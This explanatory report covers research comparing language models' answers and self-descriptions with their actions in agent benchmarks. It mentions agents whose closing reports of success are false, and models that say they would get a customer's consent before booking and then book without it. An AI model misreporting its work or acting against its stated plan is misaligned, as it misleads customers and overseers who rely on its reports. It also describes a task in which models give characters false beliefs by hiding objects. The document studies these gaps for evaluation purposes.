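# Language models tested by what they do and by what they say they would do

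## Two ways of testing a model, and what it means for them to agree

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. The chat assistants most people know are models of this kind. A model on its own only produces text, so engineers let it act by putting it inside other software, called a harness. The harness gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the command in its reply and returns the result, so that the model can choose its next step. The commands can search the web, run code or change a record in an airline's database. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

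One way to find out what a language model can do is to give it a task and score what happens. The other is to ask it what the right step would be, what it would do, or whether it would succeed. Asking takes far fewer resources, since it usually needs only a single reply and no simulated world, but it is worthwhile only if the answers measure the same capabilities as the task.

### One trip, tested three ways

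In an acting test about booking a trip, the model gets tools for searching flights and writing to a reservation system, and it deals with a customer, often played by a second model. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes an airline version in which the agent may book, change or cancel flights. The agent must list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes the database, and it must refuse requests that break the airline's policy.

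An agent's closing message that a flight is booked is a statement about its own work and can be false, so a test of what the agent does has to check more than the message. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) contains 555 tasks from customer service and related kinds of business, 93 of them in travel. Each task has its own set of checks, drawn from the tool calls the agent made, their order, the details it filled in, its reply to the customer and the final state of the records. The agent passes only if every check holds. In one run the reply, the actions and their order were all fine, but the agent had put a $15.50 purchase through twice, and the only trace of the mistake was a loyalty balance of 310 instead of 155. For the four systems on which the team made the comparison, grading the reply alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

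In a question test, the tester describes the same kind of situation and asks the model what the agent should do. For example, a traveller asks to fly on Friday instead, but the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change that ticket. The model picks an option or writes a short answer, which the tester compares with an answer key. The model still needs to apply the policy, but it does not need to find the reservation, write a valid command or notice that a search has returned the wrong date.

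In a self-description the subject is the model itself. Four forms turn up in research, and they differ a good deal in what would show them to be wrong:

- A stated plan: "I would look up the reservation, check the fare rules and then offer alternatives." The plan is wrong as a self-description if the model, once it has the tools, does something else. Researchers speak of a knowing-doing gap when a model states the right belief or plan and then takes an action that does not fit it.
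- A statement of what the task needs: "I would need the booking reference and the fare table." A tester can withhold the fare table and see whether the booking fails.
- A forecast: "There is an 80% chance that I would complete this booking correctly." One failure does not refute it. Over many tasks with the same forecast, about 80 in 100 should succeed.
- A questionnaire answer: a rating from one to five for "I double-check details before I act." This names no task at all, so the tester has to decide what conduct would count as double-checking.

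Question tests and self-descriptions are easy to confuse because their wording can be nearly identical. A grader can check the answer to "What should the agent do?" against an answer key, but can check the answer to "What would you do?" only against what the model later does. A model may correctly answer that the policy requires the customer to say yes, claim that it would wait for the yes, and then book without asking, in which case it has passed the question test but given a false self-description.

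### What a score is evidence of

Linguists and psychologists have long separated competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. In this report, "capability" means competence. A model may fail to book a flight because the search tool timed out. It may succeed because only one flight was on offer, or because the test's answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction in one direction only, doubting a model's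 successes far more readily than its failures.

Capability also differs from tendency, which is what a model is inclined to do when several actions are open to it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in mathematics. They begin with a standard formula from the theory of testing, in which the chance of passing an item depends on the model's capability θ, the item's difficulty b and a number a that sets how steep the curve is:

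P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In the formula for a capability, a higher θ always raises P. The formula for a tendency multiplies a rising curve by a falling one and rescales the product to peak at 1, so success is likely only when θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. For example, an agent with too little tendency to seek confirmation buys tickets nobody approved, and one with too much keeps asking until the customer gives up. If the upper limit goes to infinity, θ can no longer be too high, and the formula reduces to the one for a capability.

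Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also criticize "what would you do" questions because testers ask them outside any situation with real consequences. They add that tests of tendency often measure capability as well when the situations vary in difficulty. The criticism seems fair. A model that says it would choose the cheapest flight has described a preference, but it may not be able to find that flight.

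Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, underlies both distinctions. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence for construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth (21.1%) required answers in a structured format, such as JSON, which a model can get wrong even when the substance of its answer is right.

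A format requirement of this kind is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires that is not part of the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea from research on children and compares more and less demanding ways of testing analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less training data. Millière and Rathkopf describe a grammar experiment in which the question itself was the auxiliary demand. Experimenters can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one the model rates as more probable. The probabilities often identify the grammatical sentence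 more reliably than the answers do.

Question tests do not necessarily overstate a model's ability, since they too require skills of their own. To act, a model must write valid commands and keep track of a long record of earlier steps. To answer a multiple-choice question, it must weigh several options and name one in the required form. Whether any of these skills is separate from the ability being tested depends on what the score is meant to show. The syntax of a booking command is incidental if the score is meant to show that a model understands fare rules, but errors in syntax should count as failures if it is meant to show that the model can book trips with that software.

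### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed this problem in psychology in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observed that every test measures a trait by a particular method, and that scores reflect both. Two tests may agree because they measure the same trait, or only because both are questionnaires. A study with a single trait and a single method can't separate these explanations. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

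In their invented example, trait A measured by two methods correlates at 0.57. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when both are measured by the first method, but only at 0.22 when B is measured by the second. The shared method accounts for the difference between 0.51 and 0.22.

Real data looked worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The classmates seem to have rated each child mostly on a general opinion. Another of their cases compared officers' ratings of their own leadership behaviour with ratings by their subordinates. Only one of the 11 variables correlated more strongly with its counterpart in the other set of ratings than with the other variables in that set, and that correlation was 0.29.

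The same design works for models. A tester could measure trip booking and spreadsheet repair in a few dozen models, testing each skill both by having the models act and by asking them questions. If booking scores from acting correlate more closely with booking scores from questions than with spreadsheet scores from acting, the two methods share something specific to booking. If the acting scores correlate with each other whatever the task, the tester has mainly measured skill with the harness. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, requires the same of mathematics benchmarks. Two of them should correlate more with each other than either does with a geography quiz. Otherwise, the scores don't support any claim about mathematics in particular.

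Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity at opposite ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two multiple-choice tests are similar methods, so their agreement is closer to reliability. A test of what a model does and a test of what it says it would do differ much more, which makes their agreement harder to get and more informative.

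### Equal averages, equal rankings, the same items

Agreement can mean several things. Two tests may give the same average score, they may rank models in the same order, or a model may pass and fail the same items on both.

Two tests can agree on how models rank but not on their average score, or the reverse. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 on questions and 50, 40 and 30 in action, their order stays the same but the averages differ by 40 points. If they score 70, 60 and 50 on questions and 50, 60 and 70 in action, both averages are 60 but the order is reversed. Someone choosing which model to buy may only need the rankings to match. A regulator who wants to know whether any model has crossed a threshold needs the level of the scores to match. Someone who wants to use a model's answer to decide whether to give it a particular booking needs the tests to agree on each item. This is the strictest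 kind of agreement, because if every model has the same result on every item, the averages and the ranking must match too.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 tasks, each with one version to answer as a question and one to act out, and it passes 60 of each. The averages are identical, but the number of tasks it passes in both versions can be anything from 20 to 60. The minimum is 20 because the model failed only 40 tasks as questions, so at least 20 of the 60 it passed by acting must be tasks it also answered correctly. If the two results were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 36, which is 60% of 60.

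| Tasks passed in both versions | Tasks with the same result in both | Success in action after a right answer | Success in action after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 of 100 | 33% | 100% |
| 36 | 52 of 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 80 of 100 | 83% | 25% |
| 60 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0% |

With an overlap of 36, a right answer gives no information about whether the model will manage the task. With an overlap of 20, the model is more likely to manage the task when its answer is wrong than when it is right. A report that gave only the two averages would look the same in all four cases.

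Equal totals on an acting test can hide differences in which tasks were passed. In the main run of CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 451 of the 555 tasks. But Sonnet 5 completed all 21 marketing tasks and 16 of the 18 sales tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 17 of the marketing tasks and all of the sales tasks. Banerjee and colleagues also ran the whole test three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both the second and the third run, but about 5% of the outcomes changed between those runs, 15 from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Researchers who compare a question test with an acting test item by item need this baseline, because a question test that disagreed with the acting test on 5% of items would agree with it about as well as two runs of the acting test agree with each other.

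Not every self-description allows all three comparisons. A forecast gives a probability for each task, so a tester can compare it with results in all three ways. A questionnaire has no pass mark, and a rating of four out of five isn't in the same unit as the share of bookings an agent double-checked, so the tester can compare only how the questionnaire and the behavioral test rank the models.

### Self-report and behaviour in people

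People's descriptions of themselves correlate only weakly with their scores on behavioural tasks. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, collected meta-analyses and large studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlation between self-report and behavioural measures of supposedly the same trait ranged from 0 to 0.20.

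They give two reasons. Many behavioural tasks have poor reliability as measures of individuals, because psychologists designed them to produce an effect in nearly everyone, which leaves little difference between one person and the next. Low reliability caps any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation were 0.50 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.30. Low reliability cannot fully explain the weak correlations, since some behavioural measures are reliable and still correlate weakly with self-report. The two methods also draw on different processes. A questionnaire collects people's impressions of how they usually behave across many situations, while a task records their speed or accuracy in one unusual situation where they are trying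 hard. Dang and colleagues cite findings that marked narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic traits are strongly related to self-reported empathy but unrelated to scores on reliable empathy tasks. This suggests that people with these traits are able to empathise but not disposed to. In the terms used above, the tasks measured a capability and the questionnaires measured a tendency.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a tester can give a model thousands of items, which is usually impossible with a person, so poor reliability should be easier to fix in models. But repeating a test doesn't create differences between models that barely differ. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the top eight of the 16 systems finished the main run within 2.88 percentage points of each other, and systems with similar scores changed places from run to run. Among models this close, even perfectly honest questionnaire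 answers would correlate poorly with scores for how the models act.

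## Experiments that put the same problem as a question and as a task

Correlations across models are hard to interpret when the models barely differ. Paired items avoid this by giving one model the same problem as a question and as a task, so the comparison stays within that model. But it is hard to make sure that the two versions pose the same problem.

### A gap between two questions

Much of this work concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. Researchers usually test it in language models with short stories and questions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) was designed to separate recognising what someone knows from using that to predict and judge their behaviour. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and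 walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

Models nearly always recognised that Mary could not know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it anyway. GPT-4o was right on 95.6% of the questions about knowledge, 49.5% of those about behaviour and 15.3% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Every question has two options, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's errors on the last group were therefore systematic, apparently because it judged the characters as if they knew what the reader knows. GPT-5, which the team added in a later revision, scored 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0%.

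Some of this gap arose because the models did not use an ability they had. When the team put a model's own answer about Mary's knowledge back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness. The reminder helped Meta's Llama 3.1 405B much less, and it reached only 25.8% on reasonableness.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran three smaller models on several tests of this kind. On SimpleToM, the models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at recognising a mental state than at applying it. On OpenToM, the difference was at most 8.5 points, and on a test of how mental states change over time, one model did better at applying than at recognising. Worked examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on behaviour questions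 from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score on reasonableness questions from 26.2% to 14.0%.

All three parts of SimpleToM are questions, so the model takes no action, and it describes Mary's behavior rather than its own. The results still matter for paired experiments because scores on two questions about the same two sentences differ by 30 to 80 points in some cases. If a study finds a gap of that size between answering and acting, the switch from a question to a task may not be the cause.

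### Causing a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, built a test with a version in which the model actually has to act. In NCP-ExploreToM, the model receives a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with. It cannot talk to the characters, but it can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change settings such as a laptop's charge. The characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen.

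Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is really in the reception and Olivia is in the cafeteria. The model can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception while she isn't there to see it. In the question version, the model reads a story with events like these and has to say where Olivia thinks the laptop is, where it really is and where Olivia is. To pass either version, the model must get all three right.

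Slater and colleagues wrote 24 basic goals and combined them into 64 pairs and 32 sets of three, for a total of 120 goals. Each goal appears in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), which gives 600 task instances. Every belief is true in 160 of them. The team concentrated on the other 440, which each include at least one false belief and so require the model to hide something from a character.

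That was a sensible choice, because a model can often produce a true belief just by letting everyone watch. The team's reported variances imply that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed 88% of the true-belief tasks, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64%. Of the 440 false-belief tasks, Claude 3 Haiku completed one and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed none.

The other four models give more to compare. The percentages below come from the team's counts for the 440 false-belief items.

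| Model | Passed as questions | Passed by acting | Success in acting after right answers | Success in acting after wrong answers | Normalised failure lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% | 0.356 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% | 0.320 |

The four models score within 8 points of each other on the questions. On the tasks they are up to 46 points apart and their order is reversed, although Opus 4.1 leads Sonnet 4.5 on the questions by only one item. Someone choosing a model by question scores alone would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 does the task more than twice as often as Gemini does.

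Forty people also took the acting version. Slater and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 15 tasks, so that one person attempted each instance. The participants succeeded on about 55% of the false-belief tasks, more than every model except GPT-5. In a pilot, people had done unexpectedly badly using text commands like those the models use, so the team built them a screen on which they could drag characters and objects. This removed an auxiliary demand for people, but the models still had to use text. The team also excluded anyone who could not pass two practice tasks within five attempts each. GPT-5 therefore outperformed a screened group that had an easier interface but, as the team points out, no special expertise.

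### What a wrong answer predicts

If acting requires everything that answering requires and something more, a model that gets the questions wrong should usually fail the task as well. Slater and colleagues measured this with what they call normalised failure lift. It starts from the difference between two probabilities:

P(acting fails | question failed) − P(acting fails)

This is how much more likely a failure in acting becomes once the tester knows that the model failed the question version. A probability cannot go above 1, so the difference can't be larger than 1 − P(acting fails). A model that already fails nearly every task leaves almost no room for an increase. Dividing by the available room puts all models on one scale:

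normalised failure lift = (P(acting fails | question failed) − P(acting fails)) / (1 − P(acting fails))

The result is 1 if the model fails the matching task every time it fails a question, and 0 if it fails tasks equally often whether or not it got their questions right. It is negative if the model does better at tasks whose questions it got wrong.

Of 440 items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 183 both as questions and as tasks, 172 only as questions, and 26 only as tasks. It failed the other 59 in both versions. It therefore failed 26 + 59 = 85 items as questions, and it failed 59 of those 85 as tasks too, a rate of 0.694. Its failure rate across all 440 tasks was (172 + 59) / 440 = 0.525. The lift is (0.694 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.356.

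For GPT-5, the four counts are 276, 62, 74 and 28. It failed 74 + 28 = 102 items as questions and also failed 28 of those as tasks, a rate of 0.275. Its failure rate on all items as tasks was (62 + 28) / 440 = 0.205, so the lift is (0.275 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.088.

The formula is easier to read with successes in place of failures. A little algebra turns it into

normalised failure lift = 1 − P(acting succeeds | question failed) / P(acting succeeds)

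which is the proportion by which a wrong answer cuts the model's success rate. Sonnet 4.5 completes 47.5% of all the tasks but only 30.6% of those whose questions it failed, which is 36% lower. For GPT-5 the rate goes from 79.5% to 72.5%, which is 9% lower.

Slater and colleagues conclude that failed questions are moderately useful for predicting failed tasks in the three middle models, and that the link breaks down for GPT-5. The counts support a weaker contrast. Because the lift is a proportion, the same drop in percentage points looks larger for a model that seldom succeeds. The success rate on tasks is higher after right answers than after wrong ones by 21 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 for GPT-5 and 7 for Opus 4.1. By this measure, GPT-5's answers are slightly more informative than Opus 4.1's, and Sonnet 4.5 stands apart from the other three. These differences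 rest on 70 to 102 failed questions per model, so the order could easily change in another run. The measure is useless for the two Haiku models. Claude 3 Haiku's lift of −0.111 depends entirely on the one task it completed.

For all four models, the answers are little help in deciding whether to trust the model with a particular task. Even when Sonnet 4.5 answers every question about a goal correctly, it achieves that goal only about half the time.

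### Why GPT-5 did as well by acting

GPT-5 passed 350 items by acting and 338 as questions, a difference well within chance (p = 0.33 in the team's own test). The team also gave GPT-5 harder items, with sets of four and five basic goals. Subtracting the main counts from the extended ones leaves 240 of these items, of which GPT-5 passed 140 by acting (58%) and 166 as questions (69%). So GPT-5 is not generally better at acting. Two results still need explaining. GPT-5 did about equally well in both versions of the original items, while the next three models lost 33 to 50 points, and it completed 74 tasks whose questions it had failed.

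Slater and colleagues say that the cause is unclear. One of the two explanations they consider is a ceiling effect, in which the test is too easy to show a difference. They reject it because GPT-5 completed only 60% to 70% of the larger sets, and this reasoning seems right.

They also suggest that GPT-5 may handle a problem better as a task because developers increasingly train models to act as agents. This is plausible but doesn't fit the results very well. GPT-5 did worse by acting on the larger goals, which take the longest sequences of actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 33 points by acting, although Anthropic also built it with agents in mind. A proper test would compare versions of one model before and after training on agent tasks, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-5.

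The scoring of the question version may be part of the explanation. The model has to answer every question about a goal correctly, and a set of two basic goals can have five questions. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time, with random errors, will get all five right 77% of the time, which is also GPT-5's pass rate on the question version. If GPT-5's failures there were mostly random errors, they would not predict anything about how it acts, and the lift would be close to zero. Running the questions twice would show whether GPT-5 fails the same ones again. The study ran each version only once, so there is no baseline for how often GPT-5's results change between runs of the same version.

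Acting also has some advantages over answering. The models could use up to 4,096 tokens (the fragments in which they process text) for reasoning at every step, which allows a lot of reasoning over ten moves. An acting model also chooses its own route to the goal, so it can clear a room before doing anything complicated. In the question version, it has to follow the story it is given. Perhaps only GPT-5 planned well enough to benefit from choosing its own route.

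### Tools named and tools used

The questions in NCP-ExploreToM are about characters in a story. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked models which tools a task requires, which is closer to asking them to describe themselves. An agent needs a tool to look up today's weather, but not to name the capital of France. An agent may invent an answer if it skips a necessary tool, and it wastes time and money if it calls an unnecessary one.

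Li and colleagues' benchmark, KAware, has 1,076 tasks. In 310 of them every part requires an external tool, in 398 no part does, and 368 are mixed. They ran 18 models on each task in two ways. In the stating version, the model saw the task and a list of tools, and marked each tool as essential or not. In the acting version, it received the task with the tools available and could choose whether to use them.

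To score both versions, the team compared the model's set of tools, X, with the set that the task requires, T, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J(X, T) = (number of tools in both sets) / (number of tools in either set)

If a task requires only a weather tool and the model names the weather tool and an encyclopedia, the score is 1/2. When a task requires no tools, the model scores 1 if it names none and 0 otherwise, so the average score on these tasks is the share on which the model named, or used, no tool.

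Combining the two versions gives four possible outcomes for each task. The table shows them for some of the models with the widest gaps.

| Model and kind of task | Stated and acted correctly | Stated correctly, acted wrongly | Stated wrongly, acted correctly | Stated and acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools required | 55% | 39% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5, mixed | 8% | 74% | 1% | 17% |
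| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, no tools required | 3% | 42% | 8% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, no tools required | 20% | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning, no tools required | 6% | 2% | 39% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning, all parts require tools | 53% | 44% | 1% | 2% |

GPT-5 was far better at saying which tools a task required than at using only those tools. On tasks that require no tools, it correctly marked every tool as unnecessary 94% of the time but worked without them only 59% of the time. On mixed tasks, it identified the right tools in more than 80% of cases but used exactly those in only 9%. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, acted better than they answered on tasks that require no tools. Qwen3-235B marked all the tools as unnecessary in only 8% of cases but worked without them in 45%, so its statements made it seem much more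 dependent on tools than it is.

Whether GPT-5's results show a knowing-doing gap depends on the wording of the prompts. In the stating version the model is asked which tools are essential, but in the acting version it gets only the task, with no request to avoid unnecessary calls. A model can consistently judge that a tool isn't essential and still use it to check an answer, as people do with calculators. The acting version measures a tendency to use tools, while the stating version measures a judgement about need. The extra calls also seldom did harm. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max solved 96% of the tasks that require no tools, although it used at least one tool in 81% of them.

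The contradiction is clearer when a model marks a tool as essential and then leaves it out. Qwen3-235B did something of this kind in 44% of the tasks in which every part requires a tool, while the version that reasons at length before acting did so in 4%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning helps a model act on what it has already recognised. The comparison supports them here, but reasoning did not eliminate unnecessary tool use. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly stated that no tool was necessary in 45% of the tasks that needed none, up from 29% without reasoning, but it completed only 14% of them without using a tool, down from 23%.

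A model can also score high in the stating version by marking every tool as essential. On the tasks in which every part requires a tool, the models hardly ever named an unnecessary one, which suggests that the list contained few unnecessary tools. A model that marked them all would then score close to 100 on these tasks and 0 on those that require none. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 and 8.0 respectively, so its near-perfect score on the tool-dependent tasks is weak evidence that it can identify the tools it needs.

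Another problem with the reference sets is that they don't account for differences between models. Li and colleagues labelled a tool as external if it does something that language models in general cannot, such as changing a record or fetching live data, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the labels they checked. But a calculation that one model can do unaided may be too hard for another. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines need separately for each model, based on how well that model performs. For the four models it tested, whether a model needed a tool still didn't match whether it called one in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Fixed labels may account for some of the poor tool choices in KAware, but they can't be the whole reason.

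### Whole plans and single steps

A written plan is closer to acting than a list of tools is, because it names every step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compares plans that models wrote in advance with what the same models did when acting one step at a time. The 50 tasks come from five domains: stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-handed robot, delivering packages, assigning network traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital wards. Forty of the tasks can be solved, and their shortest solutions range from 2 to 63 steps.

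The language models saw each task only in ordinary language. A formal model of the rules, hidden from them, determined whether each action was possible and whether the goal had been reached. This makes the scoring more reliable than in most tests of plans, where another language model often judges whether a plan looks good.

In the written version, the model received the full task description and had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the acting version, it could look up the task, the objects, the rules and the current state, and it took actions one by one. An impossible action ended the attempt, just as an impossible step invalidated a written plan, but a badly formed command only returned an error message.

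Under these rules, acting should be no harder than writing a plan. The team proves this by describing an agent that could always do at least as well by acting as it would by writing a plan. The agent uses four calls to look up everything in the description, privately writes the whole plan as it would in the written version, then carries out the steps and submits the result. A plan of L steps therefore takes L + 5 calls. The team allowed 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest solution, whichever was greater, so a task whose shortest solution has ten steps can be solved in 15 of the 30 calls allowed. The rules are the same and nothing happens by chance, so a plan that is valid on paper must also work in practice. Checking the state along the way could only add information, which the agent could ignore.

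All four models did worse when they acted than when they wrote a plan. GPT-4o had the best result in both versions, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks with written plans and 40% by acting. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it uses the best of six prompting methods for plans but the best of only three agent designs. With the simplest method in each version, GPT-4o fell from 57.5% to 40%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 45% to 32.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 25% to 12.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 12.5% to 7.5%. The drop is smaller, but it still occurs in every model, and with all methods pooled it occurs in all five domains.

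The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, despite instructions to check when unsure, and about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that the infrequent checking explains why the agents gained nothing from feedback, but not why they did worse than written plans, which involve no checking. The team thinks the agents did worse because they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

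That is likely but untested. The team didn't run the agent from the proof, which plans first and then executes, though that would be the obvious experiment. The agents also had to look up information that the written version supplied at the start, and some may have begun acting without all of it. Trouble with the command format is a less likely cause, since a bad command was harmless and the simplest agent ran out of calls in only 0.6% of its attempts.

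Results from the two versions were similar, however, for the ten tasks that have no solution. The models recognised that these tasks were unsolvable in 9% of attempts when they wrote plans and in 8% when they acted.

The team deliberately used models without built-in reasoning, and all four are now old. GPT-5's results in NCP-ExploreToM suggest that the drop can disappear in a stronger model, so current systems may not show a gap of this size. The proof applies to any model, though. If a current model solves fewer of these tasks by acting than by writing plans, the fault is in how the agent works, because the environment is no harder.

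### Versions of unequal difficulty

NCP-ExploreToM has no such proof. In its question version, the model works out what beliefs a series of events would produce. In its acting version, the model has to work backward from beliefs to events that would produce them, which is often harder, just as factoring the product of two large primes is harder than multiplying them. Slater and colleagues also point out that the model can answer each question separately but must satisfy all the goals at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may understand what Olivia believes and still lose 33 points because it is poor at planning, which would be a different limitation from failing to act on what it knows.

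Equal scores are ambiguous for the same reason. If the acting version is harder, GPT-5's results of 77% and 80% don't show that it has the same ability in both forms. It may plan unusually well, or it may be careless when answering questions. In a third version, the tester could show the model several sequences of moves and ask which one would leave Olivia with the false belief. The model would then have to judge a plan but not invent one. Testers could also give people both versions, since a drop of 33 points in people would suggest that the acting version is harder. Slater and colleagues gave people only the acting version.

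The answers to the questions in NCP-ExploreToM are also not self-descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 never said that it could give Olivia a false belief, so it did not describe itself wrongly in the 172 tasks that it failed after answering correctly. To get a self-description from the same material, a tester would have to show the model the goal before it acts and ask what moves it would make or how likely it is to succeed.

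The written plans are not quite self-descriptions either, because the prompt asked for a plan that works, not for what the model would do. KAware comes closest, but its prompt asks whether "internal capabilities" are enough without saying whose. A model that correctly says which tools a task needs may also still fail the task. On tasks where every part requires a tool, DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6 out of 100 for naming the right tools but completed 54% of the tasks.

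## Stated beliefs and plans compared with the actions that follow

With paired items, it is hard to make the two versions of a problem equally difficult, so some researchers take the statement and the action from a single episode instead. The model writes down what it thinks is happening, or what it plans to do, and then acts in the same situation with the same information. Stating a belief may still be easier than acting on it.

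The design has its own problems. A grader has to decide whether free text expresses the right belief. Writing the statement may also change what the model does next, so the results may not apply to a model that acts without writing anything first.

### Rotten food and untried buttons

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of the knowing-doing gap in language-model agents. Models played six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it said in a separate conversation that rotten food is dangerous. Models also often climbed the stairs out of the first level, which ends the game at once.

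The team then asked seven models five questions about NetHack and recorded whether each model avoided the corresponding mistake in play. Some of the situations never arose, so only 24 cases had both an answer and an outcome. In 17 of these, the model correctly concluded that it should avoid the mistake, but it still made the mistake in nine of the 17. In the other seven, the model reached the wrong conclusion, and it made the mistake in six. The answers had some connection with behaviour, though the sample is small and the team graded it by hand.

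Most of these cases are weak evidence that the models failed to act on what they knew. A question about what happens after eating rotten food suggests there is a danger, whereas a player has to think of it unprompted. The models also had to reply with only an action, which left them no room to recall what they knew. The deaths from overeating are stronger evidence, because the prompt had warned the models.

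Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, brought the statement and the action together in one reply. Their main task was a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The player faces several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. It has to divide the presses between the button that has paid best so far and buttons it knows little about. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

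score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the current press and n is how many times the player has pressed that button. A button with n = 0 has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

The team told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose. They counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button highest, even if the numbers were somewhat off, and reported that 87% were correct. But the model usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) and seldom pressed the one with the highest score (21%). Elsewhere the paper gives 89% instead of 87% and 64% instead of 58%. It is unclear whether the 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions or only of those with a correct calculation. Either way, a correct calculation was followed by the right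 choice at most about a quarter of the time.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the model choosing the best button it has tried when an untried button scores higher. Schmied and colleagues call a choice greedy if it has the highest score among the buttons already tried, and right if it has the highest score overall, so a greedy choice can be wrong only when the model has never pressed the top button. In a separate experiment, they made the agent press every button once at the start, and Gemma2 27B then did almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

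In the paper's sample reply, Gemma writes that the untried buttons have infinite scores. A line later it writes that the green button has the highest score, and it presses green. The action matches the second statement, which contradicts the first. The study, however, treats the reply as correct knowledge followed by a wrong action.

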